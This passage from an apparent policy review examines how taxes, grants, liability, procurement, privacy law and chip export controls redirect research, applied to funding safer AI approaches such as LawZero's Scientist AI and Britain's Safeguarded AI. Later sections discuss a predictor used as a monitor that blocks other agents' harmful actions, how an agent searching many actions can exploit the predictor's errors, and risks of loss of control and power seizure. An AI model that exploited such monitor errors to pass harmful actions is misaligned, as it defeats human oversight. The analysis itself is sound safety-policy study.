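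China requires carmakers to earn credits for fuel economy and for electric and other new-energy vehicles, and manages the two kinds of credit together. Dustmann and Zhang (2025), in *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation*, found that the policy made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol cars but slowed improvements in fuel economy, because carmakers could also comply by producing electric cars. They also found that small firms made fewer petrol cars, while larger firms made relatively more. If regulators let AI companies count spending on a safer alternative towards their safety duties, the companies might do less to improve the language models that people already use.

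### Grants to new energy companies

Companies that win research grants usually do better than those that don't, but they may have been better to begin with. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) addresses this problem by using the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that applied for grants. The department funds applicants ranked above a cut-off. Firms just above it should be much like those just below, so the grant is the most likely reason for any sudden difference between them.

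An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, which is private investment in young companies. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%, or about nine more companies for every 100 grants. The grants also led to more patents and revenue, especially at firms that were short of money.

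A grant might help a company by paying for research or by persuading investors that the company is good. Howell concluded that grants probably didn't help by persuading investors. Santoleri et al. reached the same conclusion from a grant programme for small and medium-sized firms in many industries and places. Some applicants received an official mark of quality but no money, and they did no better afterwards.

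Larger grants at the next stage achieved much less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for a second grant, and Howell found signs that these were the stronger companies. A government that only made its early grants bigger might therefore achieve less than it hoped.

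These results are better evidence of whether grants increase research than of whether they change its direction. According to Howell's (2019) report for the department, the data came from two programmes, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and the other for fossil energy. The government influenced the direction of research by deciding how much to give each programme. The study didn't test whether the winners' new work replaced research on a rival technology.

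The method also provides little evidence about firms far from the cut-off. A programme ten times as large would have to fund applicants that the department had ranked much lower. And if winners took investors or staff from firms just below the cut-off, the comparison would exaggerate the total benefit. But Cohen et al. (2026) conclude in a recent review of the grants that energy projects can stimulate complementary innovation at other companies, which the comparison would miss.

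### The cost of making scientists change topic

It takes a lot of money to get established researchers to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own projects, but also sets aside money for topics it wants more people to study, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how similar each of these funding calls was to scientists' earlier publications, and looked at who applied. If a scientist passes up money for an unfamiliar topic but applies for a similar amount on a familiar one, that gives some evidence of how much extra money it would take to get them to switch.

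*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), an American Economic Association note on the study, reports that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to a call increased the likelihood of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but its effect was small by comparison.

According to the abstract of a draft, posted on Marginal Revolution as *The elasticity of science* (2018), a small change in research direction costs four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. A small change here means one standard deviation, a measure of how much scientists' new projects typically vary in their similarity to earlier work. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A small change is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine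 in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that scientists would change their research by 30% only if they expected to receive about $4 million. Changes of that size are common, but the amount is far more than any of the usual NIH grants provide. The table applies both estimates to larger groups, assuming that everyone has the same price and is certain to receive the money.

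| Change of topic | Per researcher | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (one standard deviation) | $1 million a year extra | $100 million a year extra | $1 billion a year extra |
| Larger (30%) | $4 million | $400 million | $4 billion |

A funder might have to pay more than once to keep researchers on a new topic. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. If a second round cost as much as the first, keeping 100 researchers on the new topic for about ten years would cost $800 million.

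Competition for the money could raise the price further. A scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a $16 million grant to expect $4 million on average. If the losers then went back to their old topics, the funder would pay $16 million for each scientist who changed topics.

Still, most of this money pays for equipment, assistants and experiments, so the funder also gets research in return. Myers found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants were more productive, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost. The draft was a little less positive, describing the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar.

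The NIH often uses these calls to fill gaps in its research. Scientists may have neglected some of those topics because they were unattractive, in which case the estimates would be too high for an ordinary change of topic. Political pressure could make the estimates too low, since Congress tends to request research on diseases where progress looks promising.

Money for one topic can also benefit another. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) notes that about half the patents resulting from extra NIH money are for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. That is good for medicine as a whole, but a government trying to help a lagging approach to AI catch up would achieve less if half the benefit went to the leading one.

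### When liability encourages or discourages research

Liability can raise research spending by making safer designs more valuable, since they reduce future claims, or lower it by making new products more expensive to sell. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product research and more new products when those costs were low to moderate, but with less research and fewer new products when they were very high.

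At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. A company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent 4.6%. The study compares different companies in the same period, which is a weakness because makers of complicated, fast-changing products may spend more on research and also face more claims, even if liability has no effect on their research.

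A sudden rise in legal risk for suppliers of medical implant materials provides a better test. In the late 1980s, many patients had problems with a jaw implant made by Vitek. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Makers of plastics and silicone then began refusing to sell to implant manufacturers, including those whose products were not involved in the lawsuits.

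*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured the effect on new inventions by comparing implant patents, excluding those for jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. An earlier version (Galasso and Luo, 2019) covers patents filed between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

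The comparison could exaggerate the loss if companies moved their researchers from implants to other devices. Suppose there would have been 100 patents of each kind, but the move shifted 20 from implants to other devices. There would then be a third fewer implant patents than other patents (80 compared with 120), even though the total hadn't changed. Galasso and Luo looked for such moves and concluded that they could explain only a small part of the decline.

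Implant patents by American firms fell even relative to those by foreign firms, which faced similar changes in demand and could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Any drop in demand from patients after the scandals therefore probably does not explain the whole decline. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

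The suppliers' own research didn't decline. Implants were a small part of DuPont's business, so it could stop supplying them without much loss, while small implant makers had nowhere else to buy their materials. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure leaves out the injuries some of those devices might have caused, so it isn't the net cost of liability.

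Product liability lawsuits don't necessarily reduce research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, the economists Galasso and Luo studied lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Both the companies being sued and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. But the companies' patenting didn't slow, and the decline didn't spread to other types of device. The lawsuits may have affected companies' willingness to sell new devices more than their willingness to do research.

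In another study, Galasso and Luo found that when American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, companies patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who faced less legal risk probably had less reason to buy devices that prevented injuries. Together with Viscusi and Moore's results, this suggests that moderate liability can encourage research on safety, while a large and unpredictable risk for suppliers can stop useful work. Neither finding shows what level of liability would be right for AI.

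### What carries over to AI

The car studies are the best evidence that prices can redirect research, but AI's harms are much harder to measure than the carbon in petrol. A government would have to tax something it could measure, such as computing power. This would raise the cost of world models as well as language models, since both use the same chips, and would probably favour mathematical proof. The tax would reward approaches that needed fewer chips, whether or not they were safer.

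Carmakers also had an alternative when fuel prices rose. Companies were already patenting electric and hybrid technology, and most of the biggest holders of clean patents held dirty ones too. Some AI developers, including Google DeepMind, are in a similar position with world models. Systems with formal safety guarantees are further behind. If 1% of AI researchers worked on them, a policy that raised their number by 10% would bring the share to only 1.1%, so a percentage increase that mattered for electric cars would hardly matter for a field that small.

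AI developers spend heavily on computing power and compete for a limited number of specialists, so extra money may buy less research than it did in energy. If 1,000 people know how to develop a particular approach and all of them already work on it, a subsidy would at first mostly raise their pay or help one laboratory hire them from another. More people would eventually train for the field, but that could take years.

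The cost of computing power also limits what a small grant can do. Howell's results suggest that modest early grants might help a new company build a first version of a verifier or a small world model. They give much less reason to think a government could pay for the later stage, when the company has to show that its approach works at the scale of the leading language models. Private investors might fund that stage, as they have for AMI Labs, but only if they expected to profit from a safer approach.

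Redirecting AI researchers could cost more or less than redirecting biomedical scientists. Biomedical scientists often need laboratory equipment costing more than $100,000 apiece, which someone moving from language models to world models would not need. But private companies compete for AI researchers with offers that the NIH never had to match for most virologists. Myers's figures therefore give only a rough idea of the scale for AI. By those figures, moving 1,000 researchers by 30% would cost $4 billion, about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in one month of 2026.

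Myers's finding about familiarity is more useful than the exact price. A funder would probably get more from people who already do related work, such as software verification specialists, than from trying to persuade chatbot developers to switch. Students who haven't yet specialised might also be cheaper to attract, though Myers didn't study them. AI agents could lower these costs further by doing some of the work that now requires years of training. These studies use patents and grants from before that was possible.

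The most direct warning about liability comes from the implant study, in which Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers sell to many small companies whose risks are hard to predict. A cloud company might refuse to rent computing power to a start-up with an untested approach if courts could hold the cloud company responsible for the result. The largest language-model developers would be less exposed to such refusals, because several own their data centres. Liability for suppliers could therefore protect the leading approach, even if the law treated every approach equally.

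Timing may be the greatest difference. Fuel prices affected patents within about a year, but in the simulation even a 40% rise in prices took 15 years to bring clean knowledge level with dirty knowledge. Language models change a lot in one year. A policy that worked only as fast as a fuel tax could still help sustain alternatives, but it would be too slow to replace the leading approach before most of the harm people now worry about could occur.

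## Studies of what has redirected AI research so far

Police contracts, a video game accessory and a privacy law have all changed what some AI developers and researchers worked on. American limits on chip exports may have done so too, although the evidence is weaker. Most of the people affected kept the same approach and found new uses for it or made it cheaper. The privacy law may have led some firms to use different methods, but the effect was small and the methods weren't necessarily safer.

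### Police contracts in China

A facial-recognition system learns from huge numbers of face images, and China's security agencies have far more than private companies do. A firm that wins a contract to analyse video from street cameras can use the video to improve its algorithms, then sell related products to shops. But the contract also takes up engineers who could have worked on those products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect was larger.

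The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The researchers looked only at firms that had won a contract with a security agency, because contracts also bring money, reputation and political connections, which would have skewed a comparison with firms that had none. For 387 of these firms, the first such contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person, and for 532 it came from an area with few.

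Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the government, so the team could count each firm's products. The team used an algorithm to sort the products by intended customer, based on their descriptions. The table shows how many products firms added in the three years after the contract, adjusted for trends common to all firms.

| Intended customer | Contract with less data | Contract with more data | Difference |
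| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference in commercial products equals about 20% of what the firms had produced before the contract, so access to data more than made up for the time engineers spent on the contract.

The firms that got more data were already older and richer, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and adjusting for age and wealth barely changed the result. The difference also remained when the team left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a firm's home province, where political connections might have mattered most. The size of the difference is less certain, because the algorithm identified the intended customer correctly in only about 72% of test cases, and the estimated difference in commercial products was 1.0 after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and later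 1.9.

The firms kept the same approach. They made more facial-recognition software, including more for video, which needs even more data than still images, and more software for storing and transmitting large data sets. The split between customers also differed little, with commercial products making up 51% of the combined increase for firms with less data and 47% for firms with more. By buying surveillance, the government strengthened a data-intensive kind of AI in commercial markets as well, much as the US Navy's submarines gave light-water reactors their lead.

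A government could instead try to use purchasing to help a lagging approach, for example by ordering formally verified software for hospitals and letting the supplier reuse the tools elsewhere. The Chinese firms benefited because they received valuable data that they couldn't easily get from anyone else, and a contract that brought only money might do less. Beraja and colleagues also warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage new ones from entering the market, and that their estimates leave out the harm surveillance does to privacy and civil liberties.

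### A cheap motion sensor

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. Laboratories had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for cameras that did this less well, and researchers had to write complicated software to interpret the images. A week after the launch, a Spanish student won a $2,000 prize by publishing a free program that let other devices use the sensor. Microsoft objected at first but then gave up.

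Kinect makes a good natural experiment because nobody had planned it as a research tool. Tools usually become cheap because many people already want them, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool changed the research or was a result of it. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used publications in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014 to study how research changed after Kinect's launch. They matched researchers who worked on motion sensing with others who had a similar number of publications, number of co-authors and range of topics before the launch.

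After the launch, researchers who already worked on motion sensing published more than the researchers they were matched with. Their work also covered more varied topics and moved further from what they had done before. One of them adapted vision algorithms to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. The changes were larger among people new to motion sensing. One researcher who had studied sound waves began detecting seizures in infants from audio and video together.

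The result for newcomers follows partly from how the study defines them, as people who started publishing on motion sensing after the launch. Everyone in that group had therefore taken up a new topic, and some might have been about to branch out anyway. The result for established researchers is more convincing because they belonged to that category before Kinect existed. The study also can't fully separate the effect of Kinect's low price from the effect of the work it saved. Furman and Teodoridis think the saved work mattered more, at least for established laboratories, where a $10,000 camera was a small part of the budget.

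Kinect mostly changed applications. One researcher said that the field had been moving from capturing shape and motion to using that information, for example in robots. Some people no longer needed to write their own motion-tracking software, but this was not a new way of building AI.

The Kinect case is still encouraging for anyone who wants to bring people into a neglected field. Myers found that moving biomedical scientists to unfamiliar topics was expensive. Kinect made an unfamiliar topic easier to enter by doing some of the work. Software that let ordinary programmers prove things about AI systems might also make it easier to start working on formal safety guarantees, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is now paying for tools of roughly this kind. But a funder has little control over how people use such a tool. People put Kinect to many different uses, and some users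 of a proof tool would probably apply it to making language models better at mathematics.

### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. The largest companies can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. For developers that train AI on personal data, the law works somewhat like a fuel tax, because it makes an important input more expensive. They might respond by using methods that need less data or by doing less AI research.

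The most direct evidence comes from Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*. They sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the methods needed, then compared applicants that were more and less exposed to European markets, before and after the law. The more exposed applicants filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. Applicants based in the EU accounted for most of the change. Their data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and their data-intensive patents fell by 1.5, according to a passage reproduced in Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*

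The law also seems to have reduced AI patenting overall. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of the evidence, Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) report that EU firms' total fell by 1.1% after 2018. They call the shift between methods small and note that it hardly affected American companies' wide lead, even in data-saving patents.

The study counts deep learning as data-intensive and groups several very different methods as data-saving, so whether this was a change of approach depends on which data-saving methods firms chose.

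| Data-saving method | Why it needs less data | Different approach from deep learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules-based systems | People write the rules themselves | Yes |
| Bayesian methods | The developer adds prior assumptions to the data | Often, though people also combine the two |
| Transfer learning | The developer adapts a model trained for another task | Usually not |
| Synthetic data | The developer trains on artificial examples | Usually not |

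A hospital supplier that trained its neural network on artificial scans instead of patients' scans would protect privacy but still be using deep learning. Replacing the network with rules written by doctors would be a change of approach. Both would count as data-saving, so the overall figure can't show how much of each took place.

The change also went against a strong trend in the 2010s, when AI patenting shifted substantially from data-saving to data-intensive methods as deep learning succeeded. The GDPR may have slowed this shift among exposed firms, but it didn't come close to reversing it. The patent data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence of how the law affects developers of today's language models.

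Other studies mostly agree that the GDPR reduced some activity, but disagree about how much. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) finds that countries covered by the GDPR had lower rates of AI patenting after its announcement than countries outside it. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel, and found no statistically significant effect on the number of AI patents or on the shift to data-saving methods. This only weakly contradicts Frey and colleagues, since a change of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect in so few countries.

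*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) reports much bigger effects, using records from a global cloud-computing provider. European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing after the law, relative to similar American firms. Martin and von Grafenstein give good reasons to doubt that the law caused this apparent switch to less data-intensive work. The gap was widest among manufacturers, which have less use for personal data than software or service companies. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could have produced a similar gap without any privacy law.

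There is also some evidence of the opposite effect. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of 11 large American financial companies in which those with more European business invested more in machine learning. Compliance had forced them to organize their data, which made it easier to use for AI. Eleven rich companies are too few to outweigh the patent evidence, but they show why restricting data need not lead every company to avoid methods that require a lot of it.

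The law may also have reinforced the market dominance of established firms, as Frey and colleagues find. A company with millions of customers can ask them for consent, while a start-up may have to buy data from others, which the law makes harder. A privacy rule could therefore encourage methods that use less data and still strengthen the companies that depend most on large data sets.

### Chip export controls

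In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI, not to redirect its research, but a shortage of computing power should make methods that use less of it more valuable. Brookings, an American research organisation, argues in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* that Chinese companies developed very efficient training methods as a direct result of the controls.

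The best-known example is V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen explained that its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. At an estimated $2 an hour, this would have cost $5.6 million. The figure greatly understates the cost of developing the model because it leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came first, though many commentators have treated it as the whole cost.

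Chinese developers have also worked hard on quantization, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. A model with 100 billion numbers takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on fewer chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI have both released 4-bit models. American laboratories and chipmakers are pursuing the same technique even though they can buy the best chips. Saving money is reason enough to make models smaller, so the Chinese work would probably have gone ahead to some extent without the controls.

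The chips may also have been less scarce than the argument assumes. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first set of rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as a sign that Chinese developers adapted to the restrictions. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the H800 matched the performance of the banned H100 and remained legal to export until October 2023. If the rules had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have needed the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance, so a two-month training run would have taken more than 13 months on the same number of chips. V3 is therefore weak evidence of what developers do when computing power is scarce.

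*Whack-a-Chip* provides a somewhat better test. The 2024 paper looks at Tencent, the Chinese games and technology company, and reports that Chinese laboratories have trained leading models on permitted chips, including the H20, with the help of better software. But it finds that major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips. Others could rent computing power abroad. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits DeepSeek with genuine technical breakthroughs and attributes part of its success to failures in the early controls. That seems the fairest reading of these cases.

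Statistical evidence would help to separate these explanations. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares firms that were subject to export controls with firms that weren't, but it studies their financial performance, not their AI methods. A similar study of methods would be difficult because nearly all Chinese AI developers face the same chip rules. American developers are a poor comparison group because they also differ in money, staff and customers.

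Efficiency is only one possible reason Chinese models are now close behind American ones. Another is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer could put millions of questions to an American model and train its own model to give similar answers. This can save much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers.

OpenAI has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but accounts conflict over how much distillation matters. Americans have an interest in stressing it, because copying makes their export policy look less ineffective, and Chinese developers have an interest in playing it down, because copying makes their engineering look less impressive. Outsiders can't easily settle the question without seeing the training data.

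All of these responses kept developers working on language models, the leading approach, whether by making training cheaper or by using 4-bit numbers. Carmakers similarly made petrol engines more efficient when fuel became expensive. Such improvements could strengthen the leading approach by making it affordable to more people. Distillation also favours that approach because it requires a stronger model to copy. It lets developers of language models benefit from a rival's expensive research, while those developing formal safety guarantees have no equally advanced system to learn from. Scarcity may therefore have given Chinese developers another reason to stay with the leading approach.

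### Safety as an outcome

None of these studies measures whether a policy moved AI research toward a safer approach. The privacy study comes closest, because it sorts patents by method and compares applicants with different exposure to a law. But a system that needs less data isn't necessarily safe. A rules-based system may be easier to inspect, but a model trained on examples generated by another model can inherit that model's faults.

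Researchers could adapt the same design by sorting patents and papers into language models, world models, non-agentic predictors and formal verification. They would still need a policy that affected some developers and not others. Grants are promising because researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as Howell did for energy companies.

The small size of the alternative fields would be a problem. Suppose 50 applicants to a programme narrowly won grants and 50 narrowly missed out, and 20% of those who missed out were working on a safer approach five years later. If the grants raised that share to 30% among the winners, the difference would be only slightly larger than its standard error, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Funders would have to pool several programmes or make very large grants to learn much.

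A clear rise in the number of people working on an approach would not show whether the approach was safer. To find out, researchers would have to test systems from the competing approaches on the same tasks and at similar levels of ability. Today the lagging approaches have few systems advanced enough to compare with the leading language models.

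## Current laws and public programmes that favour or burden particular AI approaches

Governments rarely say which approach to building AI they prefer, but most of their current measures help some approaches more than others. Canada, Germany and Britain are paying for work outside the leading approach. European rules fall mainly on the largest language models. California is suing OpenAI over what its agents did.

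### Public money for Scientist AI

In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit developing Scientist AI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero has secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the final sum could be smaller. According to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026), the money will pay for more researchers and a large computing facility, part of it in Canada. LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin.

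The C$300 million commitment is large for LawZero but small for the AI industry. Wiblin, who interviewed Yoshua Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by then. The commitment is worth roughly US$215 million, about six times that amount, but less than two days of OpenAI's planned spending on computing power for 2026. In July, LawZero had also announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia.

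Safety was only one reason for the funding. Riehl reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the money would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A Canadian chatbot company could also serve that aim, so the grant isn't evidence that two governments compared the available approaches and judged this one the safest.

Scientist AI estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training, software rewrites most of the text as records of who said what. A newspaper's sentence "the drug works" becomes "this newspaper said on this date that the drug works". The system has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the drug works. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner with a particular set of starting beliefs would give the statement after seeing the same data.

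For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Ordinary software then releases or blocks the answer. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the system gives no answer, and the software blocks any answer that would raise that chance by half or more. It would block an answer that raised the chance to 1 in 100, but release one that raised it to 1.1 in 1,000.

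Because training ignores what happens after an answer, a predictor that caused a run on a bank by forecasting the bank's failure would not be rewarded for being right. The developers could include the failure in the training data for a later version, but they couldn't choose between versions based on which had better effects on the world.

### The safety argument and its assumptions

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it a "formal safety case", but in the paper itself Bengio and colleagues call their arguments only "semi-formal".

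Training could produce any of an enormous number of predictors. Bengio and colleagues group them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Before training, the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group is R. Training may increase the fraction within a group by a factor of at most C, so the probability that it produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

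The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

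That number is an illustration, and independence is an optimistic assumption. If the predictor failed to recognise slow manipulation, that one failure could cause all 10,000 errors, and the fraction would be nearer 1%. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to follow patterns in which predictors often differ.

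They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world, and so doesn't directly favour dangerous ones. But they can't calculate C or R in practice. Testers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one group, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The argument also holds only if the starting beliefs and training data are neutral and the software that checks answers is adequate over a long period. In the earlier example, an answer that raises the odds of disaster by 10% passes the check. If the effects of 100 such answers compounded, the chance of disaster would rise from 0.1% to about 93%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must also limit the total risk from all answers.

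The argument doesn't cover the dangers from honest mistakes, interactions between predictors, agents built on top of a predictor, or deliberate misuse. Misuse is an important gap, since Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than unintended loss of control.

### Whether a predictor can compete with agents

Even a safe predictor would do little to reduce the danger from agents if companies kept using agents without it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that a system that can't act will always lag behind systems that can explore. The post also gives a theoretical reason. Data may show that people who take a drug recover more often, but this could be because healthier people are more likely to take it. An agent could run an experiment to find out.

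A predictor can learn from experiments that people have already run, and it can forecast the result of a new one. Bengio and colleagues add that separate software, which people can inspect, could search databases and run programs for the predictor. These points rebut the claim that Scientist AI couldn't learn about causes at all, but they don't show that the combined system would learn as quickly as an agent trained by trial and error.

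Bengio's first plan is to use the predictor as a check on other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software update. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other software compares them with fixed safety limits before allowing the update. Scientist AI has to understand what the agents are doing, though it doesn't have to outperform them in this role. Understanding them could be difficult if they are much more advanced.

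This plan would also make the subsidy less of a challenge to the leading approach. If the predictor makes language-model agents safer, companies will have more reason to keep building them, and Canada and Germany will have paid for safety work within that approach, whatever they intended.

The second plan is to turn the predictor into an agent. Software would use it to estimate each possible action's chance of achieving the user's goal and its chance of causing harm. If one action had a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of harm, and another had 80% and 0.1%, a system with a harm limit of 1% would choose the second. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the July paper leaves that for future work.

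The predictor's errors become more dangerous when an agent searches through many actions. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in 10,000 as safe. Someone who asks about a single harmful action will probably get a correct warning, but an agent that considers 100,000 of them will find about ten that it rates as safe, and may choose one because it is also very effective.

Bengio said the method might even produce more capable systems. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to adopt the method. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the language-model race might have more reason to take a risk on a different approach.

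Time and money are the more immediate problems. According to Wiblin, training a Scientist AI from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, many times the new funding. Bengio wanted to spend the next year or two on engineering. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the length of tasks that leading models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

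### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, Britain's main subsidy for an alternative approach, has moved closer to the leading approach. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In June 2025, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was still looking for one organisation to lead the programme's £18 million machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

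Five months later, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it was moving from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann took over as the programme's director in 2026 from David Dalrymple, who became its technical adviser. She now says the programme will extend those tools and demonstrate them in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists the programme's funding as open.

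Relying on other developers' AI agents for much of the formal verification may be a good use of the money. If a language model can write a proof and a separate program can check it, nobody has to trust the model. But the programme now offers less protection if language models stop improving or become too dangerous to use.

ARIA (2026) says that its directors' limited terms force them to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. But a funder that wants to preserve an alternative in case it proves useful later would have to keep funding it even if it looked worse than the leading approach for a long time, as the Canadian programme did with neural networks.

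### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's V3 used 2.8 million hours, so by this estimate it falls well below the threshold. The rule therefore gives language-model developers a reason to use less computing power, but it does not distinguish between models that pursue goals and those that don't.

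The law could also affect Scientist AI. LawZero has enough money for a training run of this size, and if it carried one out, the law would presume that its predictor posed a systemic risk. LawZero, like any developer, could try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a smaller model that it considers just as risky.

World models may also avoid these duties, because of the kind of output they produce. Under guidelines from July 2025, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A world model that makes videos from written prompts could qualify. One that predicts only an abstract summary of a robot's surroundings probably wouldn't, however much computing power it used. Other European rules might still apply to the robot.

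Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, criticise computing thresholds as arbitrary, citing American proposals that set one at 10^26 calculations. The criticism is partly valid in Europe too, because a threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power. The advantage of a threshold is that developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangers until it exists.

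The Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research. It also generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This helps approaches that have no products yet, because a start-up can spend years on a new kind of predictor without meeting the requirements that a company selling a chatbot must meet for its released models.

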